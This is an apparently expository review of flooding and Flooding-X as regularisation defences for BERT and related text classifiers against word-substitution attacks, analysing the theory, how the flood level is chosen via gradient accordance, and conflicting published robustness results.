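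Karakida and colleagues also measured the gradient of an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with b = 0.05. The gradient's length began to fall after about ten epochs, when the loss was close to the flood level, and ended lower when the initial learning rate was higher, as the theorem predicts. Ordinary training, however, reached a gradient of almost zero at every learning rate, because almost no loss was left to reduce. Flooding therefore finds weights with a smaller gradient than other weights that have a similar loss, but not a smaller gradient than ordinary training reaches.

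### Different batches pull in different directions

Both derivations use the same loss for the descent and the ascent. Karakida and colleagues state that their theorem applies to training on the full dataset at once. Liu and colleagues describe the steps as using successive batches, but they write a single gradient function for both steps.

With separate losses J_A for the first batch and J_B for the second, the combined movement becomes

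θ₂ − θ₀ ≈ −η (g_A − g_B) − η² H_B g_A

The first term disappears only when both batches have the same gradient. It is proportional to η, while the flattening effect is proportional to η². Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore makes the first term ten times smaller and the flattening effect a hundred times smaller.

Flooding descends on batches with a loss above b and ascends on those below it, so the first term does not average out to noise over many steps, as it would if chance alone decided which batches got a descent step. The term, −η(g_A − g_B), is a descent step on the difference J_A − J_B, so it narrows the gap between a harder batch A and an easier batch B. With batches, the main effect of flooding may therefore be to even out the loss, and any preference for flat regions may be secondary.

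The flattening effect could be especially weak for BERT. Ishida and colleagues trained their image models with a learning rate of 0.1, whereas researchers usually fine-tune BERT at between 0.00002 and 0.00005. The derivation's effective rate, η²/2, is 0.005 for the image models and at most about 0.000000001 for BERT. These figures aren't directly comparable, because fine-tuning normally uses the Adam optimiser, and the derivation doesn't account for two of its features. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, and it carries over part of the previous steps, so reversing the current gradient doesn't fully reverse the movement.

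### Flat in the weights, but steep in the input?

Even if flooding finds flat minima, they are flat with respect to changes in the weights, while an attacker changes only the text. Liu and colleagues connect the two by saying that a smooth loss landscape in the weights leads to better adversarial robustness, and they cite four papers. Three of these study robustness in image classifiers, and none of those three supports the claim in the form needed to justify flooding.

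Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, come closest. They perturbed the weights of many adversarially trained models and found that the more robust ones usually had flatter minima. But they measured flatness in the loss on attacked images, whereas flooding uses only the loss on clean data. They warn that flatness in the loss on clean images "*cannot* be expected to correlate with robustness".

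Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, argue against the claim that flat minima in the weights make a network robust. They compared two networks of the same design, both with about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attack, one had 0.0% accuracy and the other, which was adversarially trained, had 44.7%. Both had wide, flat minima in the weights that showed no obvious difference. The difference appeared only when the researchers varied the input and the undefended network's loss rose sharply around each image.

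Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, found that robustness and flatness can move in opposite directions. Training on attacked images raised a network's accuracy under PGD attack from 0.0% to 51.2% but made its loss sharper with respect to the weights. They relied on visual comparisons and started from a model already trained on clean images, which may have affected the result. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a much simpler classifier. The fourth paper that Liu and colleagues cite, on visualising loss landscapes, links flatness to performance on ordinary test data.

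A better argument applies to text models, and these image studies don't address it. BERT's embeddings are weights that fine-tuning updates, so a small change to the stored vector for "film" changes both the weights and what the later layers receive. If the loss is flat in the direction of that change, it won't rise much. However, the gradient for a stored embedding adds up contributions from every text in the batch that contains the word, so steep slopes in opposite directions can cancel. An attacker can still exploit the slope for a single text. A synonym's embedding may also be too far away for flatness around the original word to matter.

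Liu and colleagues' most direct evidence is a plot of loss on SST-2 as they add random noise to the input embeddings. The loss rises more smoothly for Flooding-X, their version of the method, than for ordinary BERT or the adversarially trained models. This at least tests changes to the input, but random noise is a weak substitute for an attack. In Yu and colleagues' image experiments, a change in a random direction had to be large to cause a wrong prediction, but in the direction an attack would choose, changing each pixel by one step on a 0–255 scale could cause one.

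Lower confidence could also make the curve smoother without making the model more robust. Suppose a confident model's raw score for the correct class is 8 higher than for the wrong class, and a less confident model's is 2 higher. If noise reverses both leads, the first model's loss rises from almost zero to 8.0 and the second's from 0.13 to 2.1. Both models give the wrong answer, but the second has the smoother loss curve. Flooding limits confidence on the training data, so a plot of accuracy under noise would have been more informative.

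Liu and colleagues report that accuracy under attack climbed steeply from the seventh epoch, as the loss on most batches fell below the flood level. This timing is a little more evidence that flooding itself caused the increase, but any of its effects could be responsible, including lower confidence or a more even loss.

### A different level for each example or batch

Using a single flood level for a whole batch can raise the loss on examples where it should fall. Suppose that 31 of 32 texts in a batch have almost no loss and the last, which the model misclassifies, has a loss of 3.2. The average loss is about 0.1. If the flood level b is 0.15, the average is below it, so flooding takes an ascent step on the whole batch, which tends to make the model even worse on the misclassified text.

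Xie and colleagues proposed iFlood in 2022 to avoid this. It compares b with the loss ℓ_i of each example before taking the average over the n examples in the batch:

J̃ = (1/n) · Σ_i ( |ℓ_i − b| + b )

In the same batch, iFlood lowers the loss on the misclassified text and raises it on the other 31. According to Bae and colleagues, Xie's group wanted to make flooding more stable, because repeated runs could produce models that performed differently on new data and classified individual examples differently. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) also points out that using the batch average can leave some examples under-trained.

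iFlood steers every example towards the same confidence, exp(−b). At b = 0.03 the target is a probability of 0.97 for the correct class, whether the example is obvious or ambiguous. Bae and colleagues found that this harmed calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) among iFlood's more confident predictions on CIFAR-100.

Their own method, AdaFlood, gives each example its own level. It trains auxiliary models on parts of the dataset and has each one predict the examples it didn't see. If p is the probability that the auxiliary model gives the correct label, the level for that example is

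b_i = −log[ (1 − γ) p + γ ]

The setting γ, which lies between 0 and 1, limits how far a bad prediction can raise the level. With γ = 0.5, an easy example with p = 0.98 gets a level of 0.01, while a hard or mislabelled one with p = 0.2 gets 0.51. The main model can therefore become very confident about easy examples without having to memorise doubtful labels.

AdaFlood raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.5% to 62.3%, compared with 61.6% for iFlood. But training its auxiliary models uses up much of the computation that flooding saves over adversarial training. Bae and colleagues typically use five, each trained on four fifths of the data. This adds about four training runs, bringing the total to about five times the computation of ordinary training, much the same as PGD in Liu and colleagues' timings. A faster version trains one auxiliary model on all the data and then retrains only its last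 layers with different parts of the data held out. On CIFAR-10, preparing the flood levels this way took between a quarter and a third of the time needed to train ten separate auxiliary models, and the final model was just as accurate. The levels can also be reused when training the main model again.

Other variants change the level over time. *Jitter* (Cai, Peng and Du, 2021) draws a new flood level at random for each batch, so there is no fixed value to search for. The standard version draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the draws are negative and have no effect, because the loss is never below zero. The positive ones average about 0.8, far above the levels of 0 to 0.1 that Ishida and colleagues tried on images.

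Cai and colleagues report that Jitter performs better than flooding. They also argue that it should resist adversarial examples, because inverting parts of the loss curve makes the curve flatter. But inverting a slope reverses its direction and leaves it just as steep. The inversion also applies only during training, and an attacker faces the finished model, so any gain in robustness would have to come from the weights that training reaches.

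Of these methods, only flooding with a single fixed level appears to have published results under textual attack. Bae and colleagues tested flooding, iFlood and AdaFlood on SST-2, but they corrupted the training labels and left the test sentences unaltered. All three methods beat ordinary training, and AdaFlood did better than iFlood when more than 30% of the labels were wrong. Resistance to wrong labels differs from resistance to altered words, so these results don't indicate whether setting the flood level more carefully would help against TextFooler.

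## How does Flooding-X choose the flood level?

Flooding-X sets the flood level b near the training loss at which a model starts to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new data. It finds that point using a score called gradient accordance, which compares the gradients of different batches. The score can replace a search for b over many training runs. However, Liu and colleagues contradict themselves about which sign of the score marks overfitting, and on one of their five datasets the score changed too little to locate the point.

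### What a search for b costs

A flood level that is too low hardly affects training, and one that is too high keeps the model from learning the task. When Liu and colleagues tried different levels on SST-2, even slight changes made a large difference to accuracy under TextFooler attacks.

Their main results suggest how much the choice of flood level can matter. For plain flooding, they searched in steps of 0.01, and the best result was 26.4% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2. Flooding-X reached 34.9%. Any level inside the searched range is within 0.005 of one they tried. If b was the only difference between the two methods, a change of 0.005 or less must have raised accuracy by at least 8.5 percentage points. The table gives only one figure per method, so random variation between training runs may explain part of the gap.

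Such a narrow peak would make it hard to interpret experiments where flooding fails. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, tried flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05 on SST-2 and found almost no benefit. Either flooding doesn't work on SST-2 or all three levels missed the peak.

The best flood level also depends on the data. Ishida and colleagues tried 51 levels from 0 to 0.50 on synthetic data and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy. The table shows the average level chosen over ten trials.

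| Synthetic dataset | 1% of labels flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Spiral | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Sinusoid | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Datasets with more wrong labels needed a higher flood level, so a value that suits one dataset may not suit another. The chosen level also varied between trials on the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for the two Gaussians with 1% of labels flipped.

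Searching for a flood level can easily use up the computation that flooding saves. In Liu and colleagues' timings, one PGD run takes as long as about five flooding runs. On SST-2, trying 11 levels for ten epochs each would take about 8 hours on their graphics card, and trying 51 would take about 39 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for PGD. Ishida and colleagues suggest running the candidates in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. PGD also has settings to tune, so a fair comparison would count that search too.

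Choosing b by accuracy under attack takes even more computation. On IMDB, TextFooler made about 1,783 queries per text against the flooded model, so attacking 800 reviews took about 1.4 million forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, one epoch of training on IMDB's 25,000 reviews is equivalent to 75,000 forward passes. Testing one value of b would then take as much computation as about 19 epochs of training.

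### How a step on one example affects another

Gradient accordance is based on a simple question: if training takes a small step to reduce the loss on one example, what happens to the loss on another? Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on examples 1 and 2 with respect to the weights θ. The calculation has three steps:

1. A step on example 1 moves the weights from θ to θ − εg₁, where ε is a small positive number.
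2. The loss on example 1 changes by about −ε(g₁ · g₁), which is always negative unless the gradient is zero.
3. The loss on example 2 changes by about −ε(g₁ · g₂).

g₁ · g₂ is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, so the step lowers the loss on both examples. When it is negative, the step lowers the loss on example 1 but raises it on example 2. The approximation ignores terms in ε², so it holds only for small steps.

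Liu and colleagues trace the idea to influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. An influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training example had more weight. The estimate uses the gradients of two examples and the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that for BERT would have 110 million rows and as many columns.

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) used only the two gradients, g₁ and g₂. They call a network stiff when a step on one example also lowers the loss on others. They measure stiffness as either the average sign of g₁ · g₂ or the average cosine similarity of the two gradients. They froze the network at different stages of training and compared gradients within a fixed sample, typically about 500 images for datasets with ten classes.

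Stiffness can be measured separately for examples of the same class and of different classes. In a small image classifier, training steps on one class initially helped only that class. Later they began to help other classes too, which suggests that the network was learning features useful for the whole task. Once the network overfitted, both kinds of stiffness fell towards zero, so a step on one image no longer consistently helped other images, even those of the same class.

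Fort and colleagues found much the same pattern whether they compared two training images, two validation images or one of each. This matters for Flooding-X because it uses only training data to detect a problem that shows up on new data.

### From examples to batches

Comparing every pair of examples in SST-2 would require more than two billion comparisons. Liu and colleagues therefore compare batches:

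1. Split each batch by class, for example into positive and negative reviews.
2. Compute one gradient for each class in each batch. Let g_s^i be the gradient for class i in batch s.
3. For two batches s and t, compute the cosine between each class gradient in s and every gradient in t that belongs to a different class.
4. Average these cosines. With k classes, there are k(k − 1) of them:

S(s, t) = 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ cos(g_s^i, g_t^j), for all i ≠ j

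5. Average S over all pairs of batches in an epoch or part of one. The result is the gradient accordance.

Suppose that there are two classes and that the gradients have only two entries:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch s | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Batch t | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 0) |

Every vector has length one, so each cosine is the dot product of the two vectors. Class 1 in batch s and class 2 in batch t have a cosine of −1. Class 2 in batch s and class 1 in batch t have a cosine of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The score is (−1 + 0.96)/2 = −0.02. The published formula for the last step gives −0.01 because it divides by N(N − 1) for N batches, which is twice the number of pairs. This error doesn't affect the sign, which is all the method uses.

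According to Liu and colleagues, a positive score means that a step on either batch benefits both. In the example, however, the score's sign doesn't match the effect of a step. If each batch contains equal numbers of both classes, its overall gradient is the average of its class gradients, which is (0.8, 0.4) for s and (−0.1, 0.3) for t. The dot product of these averages is 0.04, so a small step on batch s would lower the loss on batch t even though the score is negative.

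The score does not reflect this because it leaves out pairs from the same class, whose cosines here are 0.8 and −0.6. Including them would raise the average to 0.04. The score also leaves out the lengths of the gradients, so a class the model has almost learned counts as much as one it still gets wrong. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) proposes a related measure that divides by the average gradient length to keep this information.

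Some of the cosines are undefined when a batch contains only one class, which is more likely with small batches. Liu and colleagues used only four reviews per batch on IMDB in their timing experiments. If the two classes were equally common, one in eight of these batches would contain only one class on average.

### From the score to a flood level

Liu and colleagues track the score during training and look for the interval in which its sign changes. The training loss in that interval gives a range for b. They can't locate an exact point because calculating the score after every batch would take too much computation. They also don't explain how to choose a value within the range, or list the chosen levels alongside their results.

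The method assumes that the sign change marks the onset of overfitting. Liu and colleagues show that on SST-2 and MRPC the sign changed around when the test loss was about to rise. The method also assumes that the training loss at that point is a good flood level for resisting attacks. To support this, they show that the best level they found on SST-2 lies within the range given by the score. They call the best level "guaranteed" to fall in this range, but a plot for one dataset can't establish that.

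A theorem by Ishida and colleagues supports the second assumption only loosely. It shows that, for a fixed model, the flooded loss estimates the true loss on new data at least as well as the ordinary training loss, provided that b is no higher than the true loss. If the training loss is 0.01 and the true loss is 0.30, any flood level between them meets this condition. The training loss at the onset of overfitting would probably meet it too, but so would many other values. The theorem also doesn't cover attacked text.

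A simpler way to find the onset of overfitting is to watch for a rise in loss on held-out data during training. Liu and colleagues judge gradient accordance by whether it matches a rise in test loss. Measuring held-out loss takes only forward passes, and SST-2's validation set has just 872 sentences. Gradient accordance would still be useful when labelled data is too scarce to hold any back, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes another signal to track during training, based on how gradients align with the weights.

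Cai and colleagues argue that the best flood level probably changes during training. It also depends on which loss it applies to. When Zhu and Rao combined flooding with adversarial training on SST-2, the loss on attacked test data was lowest at b = 0.2, four times the highest level they tried with flooding alone.

*Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (2023) proposes a smoother version of flooding but leaves open how to choose the flood level. It suggests that any answer will probably require the user to decide how to trade one performance measure against another. Flooding-X avoids that decision by using a sign of overfitting to choose the level, but the loss at which a model overfits clean text may not be the level that makes it most resistant to altered text.

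### Which sign marks overfitting?

Liu and colleagues define a negative score as a sign of overfitting, reasoning that steps on some batches then raise the loss on others. But in their analysis of the experiments, they write that the score turned from negative to positive as the test loss was about to rise. The plot's caption is also inconsistent, treating scores above zero as a sign of overfitting but describing the change as going from positive to negative. The paper doesn't link to code that could resolve the discrepancy.

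The results of Fort and colleagues fit the analysis better than they fit the definition. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and measured stiffness throughout training. Stiffness between different classes started negative and rose towards zero, while stiffness within the same class started high and fell towards zero.

The score may start negative because a new classifier can't yet distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. A training step that makes it more likely to label one review positive therefore tends to have the same effect on every review, which raises the loss on the negative ones. This conflict should ease as the model learns to separate the classes. If this explanation is right, a negative score early in training is a sign of too little learning rather than overfitting.

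If the score crosses zero only once, the direction of the crossing doesn't affect the choice of b, because both readings give the same training loss. But the direction matters to anyone automating the method. If the score starts negative and a program follows the definition by waiting for a negative value, it would report overfitting at the first measurement, when the loss of a two-class model is still about 0.69. With b set to 0.69, the model would learn almost nothing.

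Fort and colleagues' results also raise doubts about using zero as a threshold. In their results, overfitting is associated with stiffness returning to zero rather than changing sign. A score near zero can cross it repeatedly because of random variation between batches. For BERT, the fall in stiffness between examples of the same class might be a clearer signal, but gradient accordance leaves out same-class pairs.

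### When the score barely changes

On QNLI, the score changed only slightly during training, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this made it hard to tell when overfitting began. QNLI was the only dataset on which Flooding-X did not have the highest accuracy under TextFooler, where it finished 0.2 percentage points behind PGD. They believe that a better flood level exists for QNLI but chose not to search for it, because the method was meant to avoid such a search.

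They also observe that flooding works better on small datasets with short texts, which a model can memorise more easily. QNLI has 105,000 training examples, so a model may take longer to overfit it. But neither size nor text length can be the whole explanation. Flooding-X did best under TextFooler on AG News, which has 120,000 training examples, and IMDB reviews average 268 words, compared with 37 for QNLI examples.

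On QNLI, plain flooding with a level found by search came within about three points of Flooding-X under TextFooler. A roughly suitable level may have been enough to nearly match PGD, so the near-tie doesn't show that the criterion worked. If the score barely changed on a new dataset, a user would have to choose the level by search or from validation loss.

### How much computation the score adds

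Gradient accordance needs one gradient per class for each batch. Together, the class groups contain the same texts as the full batch, so computing their gradients takes about as much arithmetic as one ordinary pass. But several small passes use a graphics card less efficiently than one large one.

A training program could reuse these gradients to update the weights, because their average, weighted by the number of texts in each class, is the ordinary batch gradient. The score would then need few extra passes. But the weights change after every update, and the derivation assumes that both gradients come from the same weights. Freezing the weights during each measurement, as Fort and colleagues did, avoids this problem but needs extra passes. Measuring 100 batches would add about 5% to an SST-2 epoch of 2,100 steps, and doing so ten times per epoch would add almost 50%.

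The number of comparisons grows faster. One hundred batches form 4,950 pairs, which require 9,900 cosines with two classes and 59,400 with the four classes of AG News. Each cosine compares two vectors of 110 million numbers. Storing the 200 gradients for a two-class task would take about 88 gigabytes at the usual precision, far more than the graphics cards that Liu and colleagues used could hold.

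*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* notes that stiffness based on cosines appears to need time proportional to the square of the number of gradients. For an average cosine, there is a shortcut. The program scales each gradient to length one and keeps running sums: U_i for each class i, U^s for each batch s, and U for everything. For N batches and k classes, the gradient accordance is then

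( ‖U‖² − Σ_i ‖U_i‖² − Σ_s ‖U^s‖² + Nk ) / ( N(N − 1) k(k − 1) )

For the earlier example, this gives (3.92 − 4.4 − 3.6 + 4)/4 = −0.02, the same result as before. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of gradients, and the program needs to store only a few vectors at a time.

Liu and colleagues claim that Flooding-X takes about as long as fine-tuning, but their timing table has a row for "Flooding" and none for Flooding-X, so the small overhead in that row appears to exclude the time spent computing the score. Finding the flood level b may also take a preliminary fine-tuning run, since b is known only after the sign change occurs. If that run lasts the full ten epochs, the whole process takes roughly twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, still less than half as long as PGD took in Liu and colleagues' timings.

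## Does flooding make text classifiers more robust?

Published results conflict on whether flooding protects text classifiers against attacks. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that Flooding-X protected BERT against TextFooler attacks better than adversarial training did on four of five datasets. Zhu and Rao found a year later that flooding alone gave BERT no protection. In 2025, Wang and Lin found that Flooding-X helped BERT a little but did not reliably help three newer models.

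Flooding does nothing until the training loss is low, and the groups probably trained their models for different lengths of time. This may explain much of the conflict between their results, but nobody appears to have tested it directly. Zhu and Rao also added flooding to adversarial training, where it stopped one form of overfitting but saved no computation.

### The 2022 results

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for ten epochs with each defence and attacked the model from the last epoch. They used five datasets and three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger). For plain flooding, they searched for the flood level and reported the best result on each dataset. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

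| Defence | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| PGD | 16.6% | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 6.9% |
| FreeLB | 15.4% | 29.5% | 32.3% | 23.3% | 8.2% |
| TAVAT | 19.6% | 27.6% | 39.7% | – | – |
| InfoBERT | 18.6% | 27.4% | 29.2% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Flooding | 26.4% | 39.5% | 38.8% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| Flooding-X | 34.9% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 27.9% | 19.9% |

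On SST-2, Flooding-X more than tripled BERT's accuracy under attack and beat TAVAT, the best adversarial training method, by 15 points. Averaged over the five datasets, it beat the best adversarial training method by about 8 points, though PGD was slightly ahead on QNLI.

The other two attacks gave similar results. Flooding-X had the highest accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack, and PGD had the highest in the other three. PGD's largest lead was on AG News under BERT-Attack, at 32.8% against 27.4%. On average, Flooding-X was 20 points more accurate than undefended BERT under TextFooler, 17 under BERT-Attack and 14 under TextBugger.

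Liu and colleagues summarise the improvement as 100% to 400%, but their results include relative gains of 28% on IMDB under TextBugger and about 650% on QNLI under BERT-Attack, where undefended BERT scored only 3.5%. Percentage-point gains are easier to compare when baselines are this low.

Flooding-X did not reduce clean accuracy on any dataset. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 88.9% on MRPC and from 95.0% to 97.5% on IMDB, which would mean half as many errors on unaltered reviews. Later experiments by other groups did not find clean gains this large.

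### No benefit on SST-2 in 2023

Zhu and Rao tested flooding by itself as part of a study of adversarial training. They trained BERT-base on SST-2 at three flood levels, which they say follow the Flooding-X paper, and attacked it with TextFooler, using the 872 validation sentences as the test set. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of sentences.

| Flood level | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Sentences still correct |
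|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no flooding) | 91.97% | 7.00% | 61 |
| 0.0125 | 91.82% | 4.93% | 43 |
| 0.025 | 91.76% | 7.49% | about 65 |
| 0.05 | 91.97% | 4.13% | 36 |

The best flood level protected about four more sentences from attack than no defence did, and the other two levels did worse. Zhu and Rao conclude that flooding cannot improve robustness by itself and note that this contradicts the 2022 result.

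Their experiment is much narrower than the one it contradicts, covering one dataset and one attack with a single training run at each flood level. They also tested plain flooding at fixed levels, without using gradient accordance to choose the level. But plain flooding reached 26.4% on SST-2 in the 2022 experiments, so the missing criterion can't explain the whole gap.

### A wider benchmark in 2025

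Wang and Lin built their benchmark because the 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues covered only two classification datasets and only defences from before 2021. They used six datasets: SST2, MRPC, SIQA (multiple-choice questions), MR (film-review sentences, like SST2), SciTail (judging whether one statement follows from another, using material from science questions) and CSQA (multiple-choice questions that require common sense).

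Wang and Lin's benchmark compares PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT, Flooding-X, two kinds of label smoothing and two kinds of temperature scaling, one of which is their own variant. They attacked the models with TextFooler and TextBugger at TextAttack's default settings.

Wang and Lin trained BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, DeBERTa-base and BGE-M3 on SST2, MR, MRPC and SciTail. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later relatives of BERT, and BGE-M3 is a 567-million-weight model that produces text embeddings. For the multiple-choice questions, they used only RoBERTa. They left out chatbot-style models such as Llama 3 because these classified unaltered text less accurately when prompted. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, prompted without examples, scored 89.5% on SST2, compared with 91.5% for fine-tuned BERT.

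The table shows accuracy under TextFooler without a defence, followed by accuracy with Flooding-X.

| Model | SST2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.59% → 11.64% | 3.94% → 5.44% | 2.32% → 7.48% | 44.45% → 49.62% |
| RoBERTa | 7.80% → 5.44% | 6.75% → 7.79% | 6.09% → 4.75% | 42.80% → 43.32% |
| DeBERTa | 8.57% → 7.36% | 9.94% → 6.66% | 2.96% → 3.30% | 47.04% → 46.28% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.59% → 4.50% | 5.16% → 4.22% | 4.81% → 4.81% | 44.97% → 48.92% |

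Flooding-X improved BERT's accuracy on all four datasets under both attacks. Across the same datasets and attacks, it raised the other three models' accuracy in 9 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in one. DeBERTa had one of the largest falls, from 39.65% to 31.74% on SST2 under TextBugger. BGE-M3's accuracy rose on SciTail and fell on SST2 under both attacks.

Flooding-X also showed no benefit on the multiple-choice tasks. For RoBERTa under TextFooler attack, Flooding-X left accuracy at 57.98% on SIQA and lowered it from 48.24% to 47.42% on CSQA.

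Wang and Lin's statement that Flooding-X "consistently underperforms", which they say agrees with Zhu and Rao, fairly describes the newer models but not BERT. On SST2 under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy was 11.64% with Flooding-X, compared with 8.73% with PGD, 8.57% with FreeLB and 10.71% with TAVAT. However, Flooding-X lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 91.54% to 89.84%.

Adversarial training also did poorly on the newer models. The next table gives the average change in accuracy under TextFooler across the four datasets, in percentage points.

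| Model | PGD | TAVAT | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| DeBERTa | −1.9 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| BGE-M3 | +1.2 | +1.7 | +0.2 |

Flooding-X improved BERT's robustness about two thirds as much as PGD did, in roughly a fifth of the training time, based on the benchmark's timings for RoBERTa on SST2. PGD did not make RoBERTa more robust, and it made DeBERTa less robust. Among the methods in this table, only TAVAT helped every model on average, and its gains on the newer models were small. Poor results on RoBERTa and DeBERTa are therefore weaker evidence against flooding in particular than Wang and Lin suggest in their summary.

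Wang and Lin offer two explanations for the weak results but did not run experiments to test either. The first is that holding the loss above a threshold keeps the model from minimising its adversarial loss and learning intricate boundaries between classes. But Flooding-X doesn't train on adversarial examples, so it has no adversarial loss to minimise directly. The second is that flooding treats all examples uniformly. Temperature scaling with one fixed temperature does this too, yet it had far higher accuracy under attack in the same benchmark.

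### Supporting figures from the same university

In *DSRM*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) report results that seem to confirm that Flooding-X improves robustness. They included it as a comparison for their own defence, which reweights the training examples. They trained BERT-base for eight epochs with three random seeds and averaged the attack results over the best three checkpoints (saved versions of the model). On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 5.7% without a defence, 8.3% with PGD and 28.4% with Flooding-X.

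Some of their Flooding-X figures are the same as those published in 2022. On AG News, Flooding-X's accuracy in both papers is 42.4% under TextFooler, 27.4% under BERT-Attack and 62.2% under TextBugger, and the three success rates also match. On IMDB, its accuracy and success rate under TextBugger are identical too.

New experiments would be very unlikely to produce so many exact matches. Liu and colleagues attacked 800 AG News texts and Gao and colleagues attacked 1,000, so chance alone would normally move each accuracy by a point or two. Gao and colleagues also trained for fewer epochs and chose their checkpoints differently. They state that they reproduced the earlier defences from open-source code, but probably copied at least these figures. Both groups worked at Fudan University, and Qi Zhang is an author of both papers.

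The SST-2 accuracies differ from those reported in 2022, which suggests a new run, but TextFooler's query count against Flooding-X is the same in both papers, at about 149.6 per text. The SST-2 result therefore supports the original claim only weakly, and the AG News figures add no further support.

The more recent *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) repeats the negative view. It describes regularisation methods, including flooding, as efficient but limited in the robustness they add, and cites Zhu and Rao as evidence. The two people who wrote the 2025 benchmark also worked on this paper, so it isn't an independent judgement. Apart from the benchmark, there appears to be no independent replication in 2025 or 2026 of the Flooding-X results.

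### Why might the results differ?

SST-2 under TextFooler is the one test that all four groups ran on BERT-base, so it is the best place to compare them.

| Study | Training texts | Epochs | No defence | Flooding | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 67,000 | 10 | 10.8% | 26.4% | 34.9% |
| Zhu and Rao | 67,000 | not stated | 7.0% | 4.1–7.5% | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 67,000 | 8 | 5.7% | – | 28.4% |
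| Wang and Lin | 6,920 | possibly 4 | 6.6% | – | 11.6% |

A different sample of test sentences would give a slightly different score, but this effect is too small to explain the conflict. At an accuracy of 7% on 872 sentences, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. If flooding had worked as well for Zhu and Rao as it did in 2022, their classifier would have labelled about 230 of the sentences correctly under attack, but the highest number was about 65.

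Sampling error matters for the smaller differences. With only 1,821 sentences, DeBERTa's fall from 8.57% to 7.36% on SST2 under TextFooler could easily be due to chance, but BERT's rise from 6.59% to 11.64% is too large to be explained that way.

Flooding has no effect until the loss on a batch falls below the flood level b, which takes long training when b is low. At b = 0.05, flooding starts on a batch of 32 texts only when their losses add up to less than 1.6. A single text reaches that total if the model gives its correct label a probability of only 20%. At b = 0.0125 the limit is 0.4, which one text at 67% reaches. Flooding therefore starts on most batches only once the model has fitted nearly every training label, including the doubtful ones.

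The 2022 training curves fit this account, since Flooding-X's accuracy under attack on SST-2 began to rise steeply only at epoch 7. At epoch 5, that accuracy was only about what ordinary fine-tuning reached by the end of training, which would be around 11%. Most of Flooding-X's final advantage came from the last few epochs.

Wang and Lin mention four epochs only when describing how they chose the learning rate. If they also trained their final models for four epochs, a score of 11.64% on BERT is close to what the 2022 curve would predict. The same explanation could apply to Zhu and Rao, who don't say how long they trained the models that used only flooding. If flooding hardly became active in their runs, the scores in their table would differ mainly because of random variation in training. Their almost unchanged clean accuracy is consistent with this.

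Training on the smaller version of SST-2 also means fewer gradient steps. With 32 texts per batch, four epochs on 6,920 sentences take about 870 steps, whereas the models in the 2022 study had taken about 12,600 steps before the steep rise began.

But flooding could still have a large effect with a small training set, since a model can memorise the set in fewer steps. On MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples in both studies, Flooding-X roughly tripled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, from 6.4% to 19.9% in 2022 and from 2.32% to 7.48% in 2025.

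On MRPC, the two studies disagree more about adversarial training. PGD added 0.5 points in the 2022 experiments and 7.5 points in the 2025 benchmark. As a result, Flooding-X was well ahead of PGD in 2022 but behind it in 2025. Dataset size and model choice cannot explain the reversal, because both were the same in the two studies.

Wang and Lin don't report which flood level they used or whether they recalculated gradient accordance for each model and dataset, though they do describe a search over five settings for label smoothing and three learning rates. A flood level that suits BERT may not suit DeBERTa, whose loss may fall at a different rate. If they used one level throughout, that could explain why Flooding-X helped BERT on every dataset but had mixed effects on other models.

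The three flood levels tried in 2023 may also have missed a narrow useful range on SST-2. But a defence that works only within a range narrower than 0.01 would be hard to use in practice, even if gradient accordance usually finds that range.

Liu and colleagues attacked the last checkpoint. Flooding works mainly at the end of training, so a team that instead keeps the checkpoint with the highest clean validation accuracy may choose one from before flooding had much effect. This choice could determine whether flooding appears to improve robustness.

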